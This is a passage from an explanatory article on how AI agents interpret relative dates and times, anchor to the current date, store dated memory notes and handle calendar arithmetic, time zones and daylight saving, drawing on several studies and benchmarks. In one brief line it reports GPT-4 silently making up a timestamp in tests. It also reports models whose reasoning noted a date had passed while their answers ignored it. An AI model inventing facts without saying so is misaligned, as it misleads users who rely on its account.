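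| "How about 4?" | 2 pm, Monday 19 August, mentioned earlier | 4 pm, Monday 19 August | 0.5 |

For the anaphoric rules, the system subtracts a penalty that depends on how long ago the speakers mentioned the earlier time. If several rules give compatible results, it merges them and adds their scores. A final check lowers the score of any result that doesn't fit the state of the conversation, such as one that jumps far into the future.

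A longer version of the study and the *Online Appendix to An Empirical Approach to Temporal Reference Resolution* work through a conversation from an earlier paper by Rosé and colleagues. The speakers first discuss "next week", which is 14 to 18 April if the conversation takes place on Friday 11 April, and find no time that suits them both. One then asks, "How is the next week?" Since they have just been talking about 14 to 18 April, this means 21 to 25 April. The other says that Thursday and Friday are both good and suggests "Thursday at twelve".

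The rules produce three different Thursdays. If the phrase refers to the Thursday just mentioned, it means 24 April, which is correct and has a starting score of 0.8. Counting forward from the last day mentioned, Friday 25 April, gives 1 May, with a starting score of 0.6. Counting from the day of the conversation gives 17 April, with a starting score of 0.4. The correct date has the highest starting score, but Wiebe and colleagues warn that the extra wrong candidates make an error more likely in practice. An agent that knew only the date of the conversation would choose 17 April, when one of the two people has a class.

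On test conversations not used in development, the system filled in 81% of the details correctly for the Carnegie Mellon recordings and 69% for the New Mexico ones. The details were the month, date, weekday, hour and part of day for the start and end of each period. With all the rules switched off, the figures were 43% and 29%. The New Mexico conversations were harder because the speakers talked face to face and often strayed from the task. Each test set had only three conversations, so the percentages are rough. Many of the system's mistakes were blanks; for the start date in the New Mexico set, it left out 23 answers and got 6 wrong.

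Wiebe and colleagues found that the last time mentioned was enough to resolve all but nine of the 238 anaphoric references in the training conversations. A mistake in one of those nine could lead to many more. In one conversation, the speakers settle on Monday 22 November, then one asks "of December?" and the other replies "of November". Counting forward from December gives November of the following year. Nobody mentions a year, so nothing would correct the error, and the researchers estimated that it could cause 21 wrong details in all.

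The rules also count only forwards, so if someone proposes Friday and then says "Thursday", meaning the day before, the system can place Thursday in the following week.

Three annotators new to the project marked the times in four conversations and agreed closely on the start date, with a kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). YouGov's respondents split over "next weekend", but these annotators had written instructions and could read the whole conversation. In 27% of the Carnegie Mellon utterances that mentioned a time, and 20% of the New Mexico ones, the speakers also restated something they had already established, whereas a one-line command to an agent has no such repetition.

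Verbmobil, a German project of the same period, built a speech translation system for people arranging appointments. The system had to make a similar distinction to translate the German word "nächste". Alexandersson, Reithinger and Maier report in *Insights into the Dialogue Processing of Verbmobil* that it used "next" if the date came immediately after the time of speaking, and "following" otherwise. The choice depended on which date the speaker meant, so the system kept a record of the dates each person had proposed, rejected or accepted.

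Verbmobil could also question the speaker. If it recognized an impossible date such as 31 April, it proposed a more plausible one and waited for the speaker to accept or reject it. If the speaker rejected it, the system asked them to repeat everything they had just said. It also checked for easily confused words, such as "dreizehnter" (thirteenth) and "dreißigster" (thirtieth). A check for impossible dates takes little effort and is worth having, but it can't help with "next Friday", since both of the Fridays it could mean are valid dates. An agent would have to notice the ambiguity before it could decide whether to ask.

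### Where weeks, weekends and nights end

Other phrases are ambiguous because people disagree about where a period begins or ends. On Wednesday 9 December, "Sunday of next week" is the 20th if weeks start on Monday and the 13th if they start on Sunday. Many people say "Friday of next week" to avoid the confusion over "next Friday", but the same wording leaves Sunday ambiguous.

"The end of the week" depends on whether the weekend counts. In their rules, Wiebe and colleagues treat a week as Monday to Friday, and their example places "the end of the week" on Thursday and Friday, which suits business meetings. If a user asks on Wednesday for a reminder to finish something "by the end of the week", the deadline could be the close of business on Friday the 11th, or the end of Saturday or Sunday. An early reminder is safer, because one on Friday morning is in time for all of these deadlines, while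 one on Sunday is too late for the first.

"This weekend" is clear enough on a Wednesday. At noon on Sunday the 13th, it could mean the rest of that day or the 19th and 20th. The activity often shows which is meant: someone asking for a film "this weekend" could still go tonight, but someone planning a two-day hike must mean the following weekend. In an example from the appendix by Wiebe and colleagues, "next weekend" in a conversation around 23 September means 29 and 30 September. That is the coming weekend, which is how most of YouGov's respondents would read the phrase.

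"In two weeks" can mean a date or a deadline. On 9 December, "Call the dentist in two weeks" means calling on or about the 23rd, while "Finish the report in two weeks" means finishing at any time up to then. An agent that scheduled work on the report to begin on the 23rd would miss the deadline, even though it had calculated the date correctly.

"Midnight on Friday" can mean the start of Friday the 11th (2026-12-11T00:00:00-08:00) or the end of it (2026-12-12T00:00:00-08:00). For a deadline, people usually mean the end of the day, but a ticket sale that "opens at midnight on Friday" may well start at the beginning of the day, 24 hours earlier. A user who means the end of the day can avoid the ambiguity by saying "11:59 pm on Friday".

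After midnight, people who have not yet gone to bed may still think of the previous date as today. If such a user asks at 00:30 on Thursday 10 December for a reminder "tonight", they could mean within the next few hours or on Thursday evening. If they say "tomorrow morning", they probably mean Thursday morning, but an agent that adds one day to the date would set the reminder for Friday.

MemFuse partly addresses this problem by instructing the model to keep its search on the named day, rather than move the whole window to the next day, when a question names the night of a weekday and the events may have continued past midnight. That matches ordinary usage, in which a party that ends at 1 am on Saturday happened on Friday night. But the same instructions define "evening/night" as 18:00 to 23:59:59, so a model that followed both rules literally would search the right evening but miss everything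 that happened after midnight.

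## Where the agent gets the current date and time

A language model has no clock. It works only from the text it receives and what it learned in training, so if the text doesn't include the current date, the model can't reliably work out which date "tomorrow" refers to. It may guess the current date without telling the user, as GPT-4 did when it made up a timestamp in Lu and colleagues' tests.

The guess is likely to fall near the end of the model's training data. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked two small open models for the current year with ten different prompts. Once the models had learned to follow instructions, both answered 2023, the year their training data ended, every time. An agent that made this mistake would also get the weekdays wrong. On 9 December 2026, an agent that knew the day and month but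 assumed the year was 2023 would think it was Saturday and work out "next Friday" as the 15th instead of the 11th.

A developer can put the date in the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the conversation. When van Adrichem and colleagues tested this, it corrected the year that a model gave for 94.6% of the 351 years they tried. They also had models complete phrases such as "In 2025 there", where "was" or "will" shows whether the model treats 2025 as past or future. On this test, the system prompt worked only 1.7% of the time. A model can evidently give the right year when asked but write as if it were a different one. The models were small, though, and choosing a verb is very different from making a booking, so the result may not apply to agents.

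### Four sources and their usual failures

An agent can take its anchor from the system prompt, a clock tool, timestamps on the messages or notes from an earlier conversation.

| Source | What it gives | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The date on which the application wrote the prompt | The conversation stays open and the date becomes stale |
| Clock tool | The time of the call | The model doesn't call it, or the tool returns the server's local time |
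| Message timestamps | The time of each message | The times are in UTC, or the model ignores them |
| Stored notes | The date of an earlier conversation | The model mistakes that date for today, or the note has no date |

Suppose the user in Los Angeles opens a conversation on Wednesday 9 December, and the system prompt gives that date. On Friday the user returns to the same conversation and asks for a reminder "in three days". The reminder should be set for Monday the 14th, but an agent counting from the date in the system prompt would choose Saturday the 12th. A reminder tool would accept the 12th because it is still in the future. If the user had said "tomorrow", the agent would have chosen Thursday the 10th, and a tool that rejects past dates would have caught the mistake.

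An application can avoid this by supplying the time again with each request. *Indaleko* (2026) describes a personal file search system that does so. When a query contains "last Tuesday" or "yesterday afternoon", the system gives the model the current timestamp, and the model writes a database query with exact start and end times.

The current time needs a time zone, whether it comes from the application or a clock tool, so that the model doesn't count from a UTC server's date. "Wednesday 9 December 2026, 17:30, Los Angeles (UTC-8)" is a good format, and it includes the weekday so the model doesn't have to work it out.

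No one seems to have directly measured how often agents set wrong dates because of a stale system prompt or a server in another time zone. A developer can test for both fairly easily by leaving a conversation open overnight and by setting the test clock to early evening in Los Angeles.

### An early calendar tool

Researchers gave language models access to the date well before today's agents existed. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model at Meta to use five tools, including a calendar that takes no input and returns a sentence such as "Today is Monday, January 30, 2023."

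To make training data, the researchers had a model insert possible tool calls into web text. They kept a call if its result made the next words easier to predict. In one example, a notice about opening hours contained "Friday, March 10", and inserting "Today is Thursday, March 9, 2017" after "Friday" made "March 10" easier for the model to predict. Training on many such examples taught the model where knowing today's date would help.

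"Toolformer: Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Use Tools" tested a calendar tool on questions such as "What day of the week was it 30 days ago?", which require knowing today's date. The Toolformer model answered 27.3% correctly, compared with 3.9% for the model it was built from and 0.8% for GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger than either.

Toolformer called the calendar for only 54.8% of the questions. Even if every correct answer came after a call, about half of the calls led to a wrong answer. Toolformer could make only one tool call per question, so it had to do the date arithmetic itself after reading the calendar. Toolformer is now obsolete, and many recent models call a clock far more reliably.

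### Timestamps that models don't use

If the application puts a timestamp on every message, the model doesn't need to call a clock, but it does have to use the timestamps. The 2025 study *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* tested whether models do this when a user asks about something the agent has already looked up. The agent can either answer from the earlier result or call the tool again. After three hours, the earlier result is probably useless if it is a share price, but still usable if it is the radius of a planet.

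The researchers designed 76 scenarios and used GPT-4o to generate conversations from examples they had written. After checking these, they had 1,864, each in three versions that differed only in the time before the user's last message. For fast-changing information such as share prices, this gap averaged three seconds, three minutes and three hours. For slow-changing information such as an airline's baggage rules, it averaged three minutes, three days and three months.

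At least five people judged each of the 5,592 versions, and the researchers kept the 3,016 with a clear preference. They report that people preferred a new tool call in 1,112 of these and a direct answer in 1,904. (The paper's description of its cut-offs conflicts with its scoring scale, so the split is less certain than the total.)

The score is the average of two rates: how often the model called a tool when people wanted a call, and how often it answered directly when they didn't. A model that always called a tool or chose at random would score 50%. Without timestamps, the best of the 18 models scored just above 55%. This is unsurprising because the three versions of a conversation were then identical, and the model could judge only from the content. With timestamps, no model scored above 65%.

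Most models called tools more often overall when given timestamps, including when people preferred a direct answer. They also made more calls in longer conversations, even among conversations with similar time gaps. The models may have been using the number of messages as a rough measure of elapsed time. Six Qwen3 models included a timestamp in their reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases.

Adding the elapsed time to each message ("2 minutes passed"), so that the models didn't have to subtract, raised scores by at most four percentage points. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect, and detailed examples helped substantially mainly with advanced reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini. Further training on 50 of the scenarios greatly improved several small open models on the other 26.

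Stating the time does help in some tasks. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated the terms of a job. When the limit was a number of turns, they almost always reached a deal. When the limit was in real time, they often did substantially better if the researchers showed them how much time was left. An agent can act directly on "one minute left", but after reading "2 minutes passed" it must still judge whether a particular fact has changed.

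The 2025 results are weak evidence about reminders. The models are old, and the study measured whether they matched people's preferences about checking again, not whether they found the right date. A request containing "tomorrow" is also a much stronger cue to look for the date than a question about a baggage allowance.

Das (2026), in *TIME*, also found that training helps models respond to gaps in a conversation. Some training messages contained only a timestamp, to represent silence. The test had 77 short dialogues, including 11 in which the user returned after a gap and 11 involving time zones. Qwen3-32B scored 37.4 out of 100 with its normal reasoning and 64.8 after training. Before training, it did reasonably well on time zones even with reasoning turned off, but poorly on gaps. Das developed the test alongside the training method and used a single language model as judge, so the improvement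 may be smaller elsewhere.

### When only the date has changed

The November 2026 study by Su and colleagues, in which models treated past appointments as upcoming, also tested whether the models looked up the date and what helped them use it. Each test begins with a conversation on 1 March 2026. In one, the user has a medical check-up at 9 am on 6 May. The agent's notes cover fasting, the documents to bring, an unrelated invitation, and the user's plan to rest tonight and try again tomorrow.

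The researchers used the same notes and the same later question from the user about the evening in every test. They changed only the simulated clock, setting it to 15 days or one day before the appointment, or 30 or 120 days after it. Once the date has passed, the agent should stop helping the user prepare, but it should not assume that the user went.

The study collected 940 responses from five models, which the researchers call "routes" because all five ran through a shared gateway. It covered 14 kinds of event, such as visa interviews and thesis defences, and some tests added five more.

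Most of the models could compare dates. In a separate test that gave them the dates explicitly, four of the five answered 69 or 70 of 70 questions correctly. The fifth, qwen3-vl-plus, answered 57 correctly and failed 13 of the 14 questions that asked it to recognize a date as past.

The same four models also called the clock in 157 of the 168 cases where the user's message didn't include the date. When the appointment date had passed, 42 of the 92 answers that followed a clock call still treated the appointment as upcoming, as did 31 of the 32 answers without a clock call.

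The next table shows how much the models differed. The first two columns of figures cover the 28 responses per model in which the date had passed and the user's message didn't give the current date. The last column also includes tests in which the researchers supplied the date. Some totals are below 28 because the automated judge could not classify every answer.

| Model | Called the clock | Treated the appointment as upcoming after a call | Reasoning noted the date had passed, but the answer ignored it |
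|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 | 20 of 24 | 58 of 87 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 25 | 19 of 23 | 53 of 88 |
| hy3 | 25 | 3 of 24 | 5 of 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 84 |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 0 | – | – |

In one of the 116 cases in the last column, the clock showed 5 June, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash noted in its reasoning that 6 May was a month ago. It then advised the user to write down the details of the 6 May appointment, go to bed early and try again tomorrow.

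### What reduced the stale answers

Su and colleagues tried three ways of helping the models: putting the current date in the user's message, inserting the result of a clock call before the model answered, and adding a note with both dates and whether the appointment had passed. They compared each with the original test, using the same model, event and date.

| Help | Stale answers without it | Stale answers with it | Pairs compared |
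|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the user's message | 71 | 28 | 118 |
| Inserted clock result | 73 | 32 | 124 |
| Stated date relation | 73 | 0 | 123 |

More than half of the improvement from the first two methods came from qwen3-vl-plus, which had never called the clock after the appointment date. Its stale answers fell from 25 of 26 to one when the message included the date, and to none with the clock result. For the other four models together, including the date in the message reduced stale answers from 46 to 27 of 92, and the clock result reduced them from 48 to 32 of 98. The clock result hardly changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stale answers (21 to 19 of 25), presumably because that model had already been reading the clock.

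Supplying the date therefore helps a model that doesn't look it up, but helps less with one that looks it up and then ignores it. Stating the relation between the dates worked for every model because a program had already compared them and put the result in words.

The models also did well when the user made the date part of the question. When asked for advice as of a date 15 days before the appointment, they treated the appointment as upcoming in all 70 answers, and when the date was 30 days after it, they did so in none of the 69 answers. This gives some reason to expect that models will handle a request such as "remind me tomorrow", where the date is central, better than a vague question about the evening.

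As a side effect of the stated relation, the model used wording associated with a completed event in 102 of 189 answers, although the notes didn't show whether the user had attended. That count comes from a word search that also picks up hedged phrases, so the number of false assumptions is probably lower. But an agent that wrongly assumed a check-up had happened might never suggest rebooking it.

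The conversations were synthetic and in Chinese, which limits the findings. The user's question also explicitly invited the agent to use what it already knew, which may have encouraged the models to repeat old notes. The scoring looks fairly dependable, because a second judge, also a language model, agreed with the first in 366 of 379 cases on whether an answer treated the appointment as upcoming. The answers were less stable. When the researchers repeated 48 of the tests, the classification stayed the same in 35.

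The study also measured advice rather than tool calls, so it can't show how often an agent would set a reminder for an appointment that has passed. A calendar that rejects past dates would block some of those calls.

### "Tomorrow" in a stored note

When the researchers inserted the clock result, stale answers rose from 18 of 93 after a 30-day absence to 30 of 93 after 120 days. Su and colleagues suggest that models read "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes as relative to the day the user returned. Some stale answers did repeat the plan to rest tonight and try again tomorrow almost word for word. The researchers didn't test notes with dates in place of those words, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

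The risk is clear in agent memory, the notes that an application saves from one conversation and gives to the model in later ones. On Wednesday 9 December, a user mentions a dentist appointment "tomorrow". If the agent saves "The user has a dentist appointment tomorrow" and retrieves the note on Monday the 14th, the note seems to refer to Tuesday the 15th, but the appointment was on Thursday the 10th. If the note is undated, the model can't recover the right day.

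The agent should therefore convert "tomorrow" when it writes the note, while it still has the anchor. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes this a rule for the reference notes in its test of long-term memory for agents. Each conversation in the test has a date and time, and the notes must use these to convert relative times to absolute dates where possible. In a note about a conversation on 9 June 2026, "yesterday" would become "yesterday (2026-06-08)" or just the date. "Recently" stays unchanged, because converting it would mean inventing a date. The rule is a design choice, not a measured improvement.

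Conversion can also make an error permanent. If the agent takes the date from a UTC server at 17:30 on 9 December, it will save the dentist appointment as the 11th. An agent that saved only "2026-12-11" would have no way to discover the mistake later. It is safer to keep the user's word, the converted date and the time of the original message:

```
note:     The user has a dentist appointment tomorrow (2026-12-10).
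said at:  2026-12-09T17:30:00-08:00
```

*DimMem* (2026) similarly converts relative times using the message's timestamp, saves the result in a separate field, and requires the note's text to agree with it.

*SodaMem* (Wan, Wu and Lyu, 2026) stores up to three kinds of time for each fact: when the user mentioned it, when it happened or will happen, and how long it remains valid. The dentist note would have a mention time of 9 December and an occurrence time of 10 December. If the user later moved the appointment, the system would mark the old note as no longer valid. SodaMem answered 92.8% of questions correctly in the best of three runs on a standard memory test. That score is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the date conversion contributed.

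Some systems convert the phrase only when they read the note. This can work only if the note keeps the date of its conversation. *EnSIMem* (2026) gives an example in which Melanie mentions a book she read "last year". EnSIMem kept the date of that conversation and could answer 2022, while another memory system, Memora, found no evidence. This is a single case that EnSIMem's developers chose.

Phrases like "last week" are still ambiguous when they are read later. In an example from the instructions in *Memory Shot for Long-Term Dialogue* (2026), someone says on Sunday 7 May 2023 that they went to the park "last week", and the instructions place the visit in late April. That fits if weeks start on Monday, which makes "last week" 24 to 30 April. If weeks start on Sunday, it was 30 April to 6 May, which is mostly early May.

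*TiMem* (2026) requires the model to keep phrases such as "last night" when it summarizes a conversation, and forbids it from calculating dates from timestamps. This prevents the model from adding a wrong date, but interpreting the phrase then requires a date stored outside the summary. If a later summary combined several days, "last night" could mean the night before any of them.

An agent that searches its memory may have to use two reference dates at once. Suppose the user asks on 14 December, "What did I tell you last week about the dentist?", and the agent finds a note from 9 December that mentions "tomorrow". "Last week" counts from the 14th, while "tomorrow" counts from the 9th. *Memory Type Varies* (2026) instructs the model to resolve phrases in the question from the date of the question. *Memory-R2* (2026) has its model use the timestamp of the stored memory instead, which is right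 for the words in a note but would be wrong for the user's "last week".

The user's estimate may also be wrong. Wan and colleagues give the example of someone who says "two months ago" about something that happened three months ago. Even if the agent calculates the dates correctly, a search restricted to them would miss the event, so SodaMem ranks notes from that period higher without excluding the others.

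A note with the right date can still mislead the agent about what happened. "The user has a dentist appointment on 2026-12-10" records a plan, so an agent reading it on 14 December cannot tell whether the user went. Tao and colleagues require notes to distinguish "plans to" from "has done". An agent that kept to this distinction could ask how the appointment went, or whether the user still needs to book one.

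## Calendar arithmetic, time zones and daylight saving

An agent that knows the current date and has interpreted a phrase correctly still has to calculate the date or time the phrase refers to. The rules are short, and ordinary code applies them reliably. Language models that calculate without code are much less consistent, and their accuracy depends heavily on the model, the size of the calculation and whether they write out their steps.

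### Counting days, weeks and months

For the nearest coming weekday, the number of days ahead is (target − current) mod 7, counting Monday as 1. On Wednesday 9 December, this gives 2 for Friday. For Monday it gives (1 − 3) mod 7 = 5, so the date is the 14th. When the subtraction gives a negative number, as it does here, the remainder operator in JavaScript and C returns −2 instead of 5, which gives the past date of Monday the 7th. Adding 7 before taking the remainder avoids the problem.

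If the target is the current weekday, the formula gives zero days. Adding 7 is right for "next Friday" but not always for "Friday" alone. If a user says "Friday at 5 pm" at 9 am on a Friday, it could mean the same day, but at 6 pm it has to mean the following week. So a program needs the time of day as well as the date.

The formula also needs the current weekday, which an agent with only a Unix timestamp must work out. At 17:30 on 9 December in Los Angeles, the timestamp is 1796866200. Subtracting 28,800 seconds for the eight-hour offset, dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day and dropping the fraction gives 20,796 whole days since 1 January 1970, a Thursday. Dividing 20,796 by 7 leaves a remainder of 6, and six days after a Thursday is a Wednesday. Without the subtraction, the agent would get 20,797 days, an exact number of weeks, and therefore Thursday, the weekday in UTC.

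An agent can resolve "30 days from now" by adding 30 to the day of the month, then subtracting the length of each month that has passed. From 9 December 2026, 9 + 30 = 39 and 39 − 31 = 8, so the date is 8 January 2027. Longer periods require more subtractions. For 250 days from 9 December, the total is 259, and subtracting the lengths of the eight months from December to July leaves 16, so the date is 16 August 2027. Getting one month's length wrong makes the final date wrong.

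"A month from now" usually means the same day of the next month, so on 9 December it means 9 January, a day later than "30 days from now". This rule fails for "a month from 31 January", because February has no 31st. In 2027, Python's dateutil library would give the last day of February, the 28th, while JavaScript's built-in date object would carry the three extra days over to 3 March. Counting 30 days gives a third answer, 2 March. Most people would probably accept 28 February for a bill or a reminder, but that is only a convention, and the user may have meant another date.

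The order of the steps can also change the result. Suppose a program sets a monthly reminder starting on 31 January and uses the last day of the month when a date doesn't exist. Counting each date from the previous one gives 28 February, 28 March and 28 April, while counting each from the original gives 28 February, 31 March and 30 April.

### How accurately models add days

Gaere and von Wangenheim (2025), in *PRIMETIME*, tested date calculation separately from the other skills that most benchmarks mix with it. They wrote a program that generates questions for three tasks:

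- Translation: rewrite an untidy date in ISO 8601 format. For example, "Feb/Sun 26th,7111 ,1 AM 45" becomes 7111-02-26T01:45:00.
- Add-250: add 250 days to a date already in ISO 8601 format.
- Event Planning: decide whether someone who needs 250 days to prepare, and starts on a given date, will be ready for an event.

One planning question is whether preparation starting on 2 January 2028 would finish in time for an event on 27 August. It would end on 8 September, so the answer is no.

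The researchers gave each commercial model 100 questions per task and repeated them with eight or nine prompt styles, some of which included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage correct across these prompts for some of the models.

| Model | Translation | Add-250 | Event Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89–98 | 88–97 | 60–86 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89–94 | 91–95 | 97–100 |
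| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | – | 24–100 | 99–100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–90 | 71–100 | 98–100 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 70–92 | 67–85 | 50–99 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78–88 | 36–74 | 32–80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62–75 | 22–30 | 41–48 |

Event Planning questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score 50%. The task can also be easier than Add-250 because answering doesn't require the exact date. Its dates also fall between 2027 and 2036, while those in the other two tasks range from the year 1000 to 9999.

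The wording of the prompt often mattered as much as the choice of model. Gemini 3 Flash added 250 days correctly every time with the plainest prompt, but only 24% of the time with one that included examples. On Event Planning, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 54% and 68% without instructions to reason step by step, and 100% with them. An agent that writes a date into a tool call without first working it out is much like a model asked for an immediate answer. A developer who relies on the model's own arithmetic should at least let it write out its working before the call.

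When models failed at Add-250, they usually gave a well-formed date that was more than 100 days off. A simple check could catch some of these mistakes, since a reminder for "in two weeks" shouldn't be four months away. Small mistakes are harder to notice. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (Shbita, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) lists off-by-one errors and inconsistent weekday arithmetic among the common failures in time questions. Training aimed at such weaknesses raised the accuracy of IBM's small Granite 3.3 model on a standard test from 25.4% to 48.9%.

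Most requests to an agent involve far fewer than 250 days. The only results in *PRIMETIME* for other periods come from a very small model, Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters, which Gaere and von Wangenheim trained specifically to add days. The table gives its percentage accuracy after training on different numbers of examples.

| Days to add | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples | 1 million examples |
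|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 90.5 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| 1 to 100 | 36.2 | 92.4 | 99.9 |
| 1 to 250 | 7.4 | 81.3 | 99.9 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.7 | 28.2 | 93.5 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 20.0 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 12.3 |

The model learned to add a few days much sooner than it learned to add hundreds. Gaere and von Wangenheim attribute the difficulty to the width of the range and report that moving a range to higher numbers doesn't affect performance, but their figures don't fully support this. After a million examples, the model scored 93.5% on the range 1 to 1,000 and 20.0% on the range 1,001 to 2,000, which is equally wide.

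General models probably also resolve "in three days" more reliably than "in 250 days", though these results don't establish this. Every commercial model in the study is now out of date. The newest, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and the preview of Gemini 3 Flash, are about a year old, and their developers have since released stronger models.

The researchers suggest that a general model could pass date calculations to a small trained model. The same half-billion-parameter Qwen reached 100% on Add-250 after 50,000 examples, but the test questions came from the program that generated its training data. As the researchers acknowledge, adding days is trivial in any programming language, so it is hard to see why a developer would use a second model instead of a line of code.

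### Is the problem how models read dates?

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which don't always match the parts of a date. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, splits "2034" into four digits and "Oktoba", the Hausa word for October, into three pieces. This splitting could make date arithmetic harder. Or the model may identify the date correctly but represent it internally in a form that is hard to calculate with.

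Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared these explanations. They started with 750 English questions on date arithmetic, time zone conversion and the order of events. They translated these into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa and wrote each question with four date formats, which made 15,000 questions in all. Some formats used the Islamic or Chinese lunar calendar. (Converting dates between calendars is a separate difficulty, which another benchmark, SPAN, measures.)

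To measure how badly a tokenizer breaks up a date, the researchers used a score from 0 to 1:

F = 0.2s + 0.2d + 0.1n + 0.5θ.

Here s is 1 if the tokenizer splits a unit such as the year, d is 1 if it loses a separator, n reflects the number of extra tokens, and θ measures how far the pieces differ from a sensible division into day, month and year. The weights come from people's ratings of how serious each kind of split is. In Gemma 3, a German date scored 0.50 and a Hausa one 0.78.

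To test the second explanation, they checked whether a linear formula could recover the year from the model's internal activations. If it can, the model represents years roughly along a straight line, which might make it easier for the model to add or subtract years.

In date arithmetic, models whose tokenizers broke up dates more were less accurate, with a strong correlation in Hausa (−0.97) and Arabic (−0.89) but a weak one in English (−0.17). Across the three tasks, accuracy correlated strongly with the models' linear representation of time in English (0.77) and Chinese (0.75), but barely in Hausa (0.10). In a regression over 285,000 answers, broken-up dates were likewise the better predictor of errors in Arabic and Hausa, while the internal representation was the better predictor in English, German and Chinese.

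The evidence that tokenization causes the errors is weaker than these correlations make it seem. A model trained on very little Hausa is likely to split Hausa dates badly and also to understand Hausa questions badly, so the splitting may not cause the failures. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that two languages can't represent all languages with little training data.

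Some scores are also odd. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 answered 19.0% of the English questions correctly, while the 4-billion version answered 54.7%. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at dates, so the way it answered may have affected the result. The researchers didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, and they tested only old models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. For an English-speaking user, the study gives little reason to blame tokenization when an agent gets a date wrong.

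### From a date to an instant

A date and clock time identify an instant only together with an offset from UTC. When it is 17:00 on Friday 11 December in Los Angeles, it is 06:45 on Saturday in Kathmandu, where the offset is +05:45. Honolulu (−10:00) and Kiritimati in Kiribati (+14:00), on opposite sides of the international date line, are exactly 24 hours apart, so they have the same clock time on different days.

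A time zone such as America/Los_Angeles is a set of rules for finding the UTC offset at any given instant, and that offset changes when daylight saving time begins or ends. Suppose the user in Los Angeles asks on 9 December for a reminder "in 100 days at 5 pm". The date is 19 March 2027, after daylight saving time has begun, so the correct timestamp is 2027-03-19T17:00:00-07:00. An agent that calculated the date correctly but kept December's offset of −08:00 would set the reminder for 6 pm.

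Under current US rules, clocks in Los Angeles go forward on Sunday 14 March 2027. One minute after 1:59 am, the time is 3:00 am:

```
2027-03-14T01:59:00-08:00  +  1 minute  =  2027-03-14T03:00:00-07:00
```

When daylight saving time starts in Los Angeles, local clocks jump from 1:59 am to 3:00 am, while UTC moves from 09:59 to 10:00 as usual. Since 2:30 am doesn't exist in Los Angeles that day, an agent asked for a reminder at 2:30 has to choose another time or ask the user.

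On Sunday 7 November 2027, clocks in the US Pacific time zone go back from 2:00 am to 1:00 am, so the hour between them happens twice. A user who says "1:30 am" could mean 2027-11-07T01:30:00-07:00 or, an hour later, 2027-11-07T01:30:00-08:00.

A clock change affects requests made the day before, as well as the rare reminder set for 2:30 a.m. On these two weekends, "24 hours later" and "same time tomorrow" give different results, because the first counts elapsed time and the second refers to the clock.

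| Time of request in Los Angeles | 24 hours later | Same time tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 13 March 2027, 17:00 | Sunday, 18:00 | Sunday, 17:00, after 23 hours |
| Saturday 6 November 2027, 17:00 | Sunday, 16:00 | Sunday, 17:00, after 25 hours |

To add hours or minutes, a program should convert the starting time to UTC, add the period and convert back. To add days, weeks or months, it should change the local date, keep the clock time and look up the UTC offset for the new date. "In a day" could call for either procedure. Someone who takes a tablet every 24 hours may want elapsed time, but someone who wants to move dinner back a day wants the same clock time.

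Countries change their clocks on different dates. In 2027, London's clocks go forward on 28 March, two weeks after those in Los Angeles. During those two weeks, London is seven hours ahead of Los Angeles instead of the usual eight. If a weekly call stays at 9 am in Los Angeles, the person in London has to join an hour earlier. An agent needs both cities' UTC offsets and has to identify which city's local time the meeting follows.

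### Testing models on civil time

CivilTime-Bench, which the researchers behind *When 1+1 ≠ 2* released in November 2026, tests these rules directly. Each question gives whatever starting date, time and zone it requires, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can find its own anchor. The answer must take one of five forms. Here they are with examples from Los Angeles:

```
no valid time:          ABSTAIN
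date or week:           2026-12-11  or  2026-W50
one instant:            2026-12-11T17:00:00-08:00
two possible instants:  2027-11-07T01:30:00-07:00||2027-11-07T01:30:00-08:00
an interval:            2026-12-11T17:00:00-08:00..2026-12-11T18:00:00-08:00
```

The interval includes its start but not its end. For example, a model could use the first form for 2:30 am on 14 March 2027 if the question says to abstain when a time doesn't exist.

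A program generated 10,000 questions for testing and 60,011 for training. GPT-5 Pro wrote a further 500 in more natural language, with settings such as billing cutoffs and compliance deadlines, and three people checked them. Of the GPT-5 Pro questions, 150 are about skipped or repeated hours, 60 are about business days, 50 involve the date line, and 50 ask for relative days such as "next Monday". An answer is correct only if it matches the key exactly after its format is tidied, so an error of one minute counts the same as an error of one month.

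The researchers tested seven models. The next table gives the percentage of the 500 naturalistic questions that each model answered correctly. The fine-tuned versions had extra training on the 60,011 generated questions.

| Model | No examples | Eight examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 73.2 | 67.8 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.8 | 63.6 | – |
| Phi-4 14B | 28.0 | 46.4 | 36.6 |
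| Mistral 7B | 17.0 | 35.8 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0 | 41.4 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2 | 51.8 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 42.2 | 39.6 |

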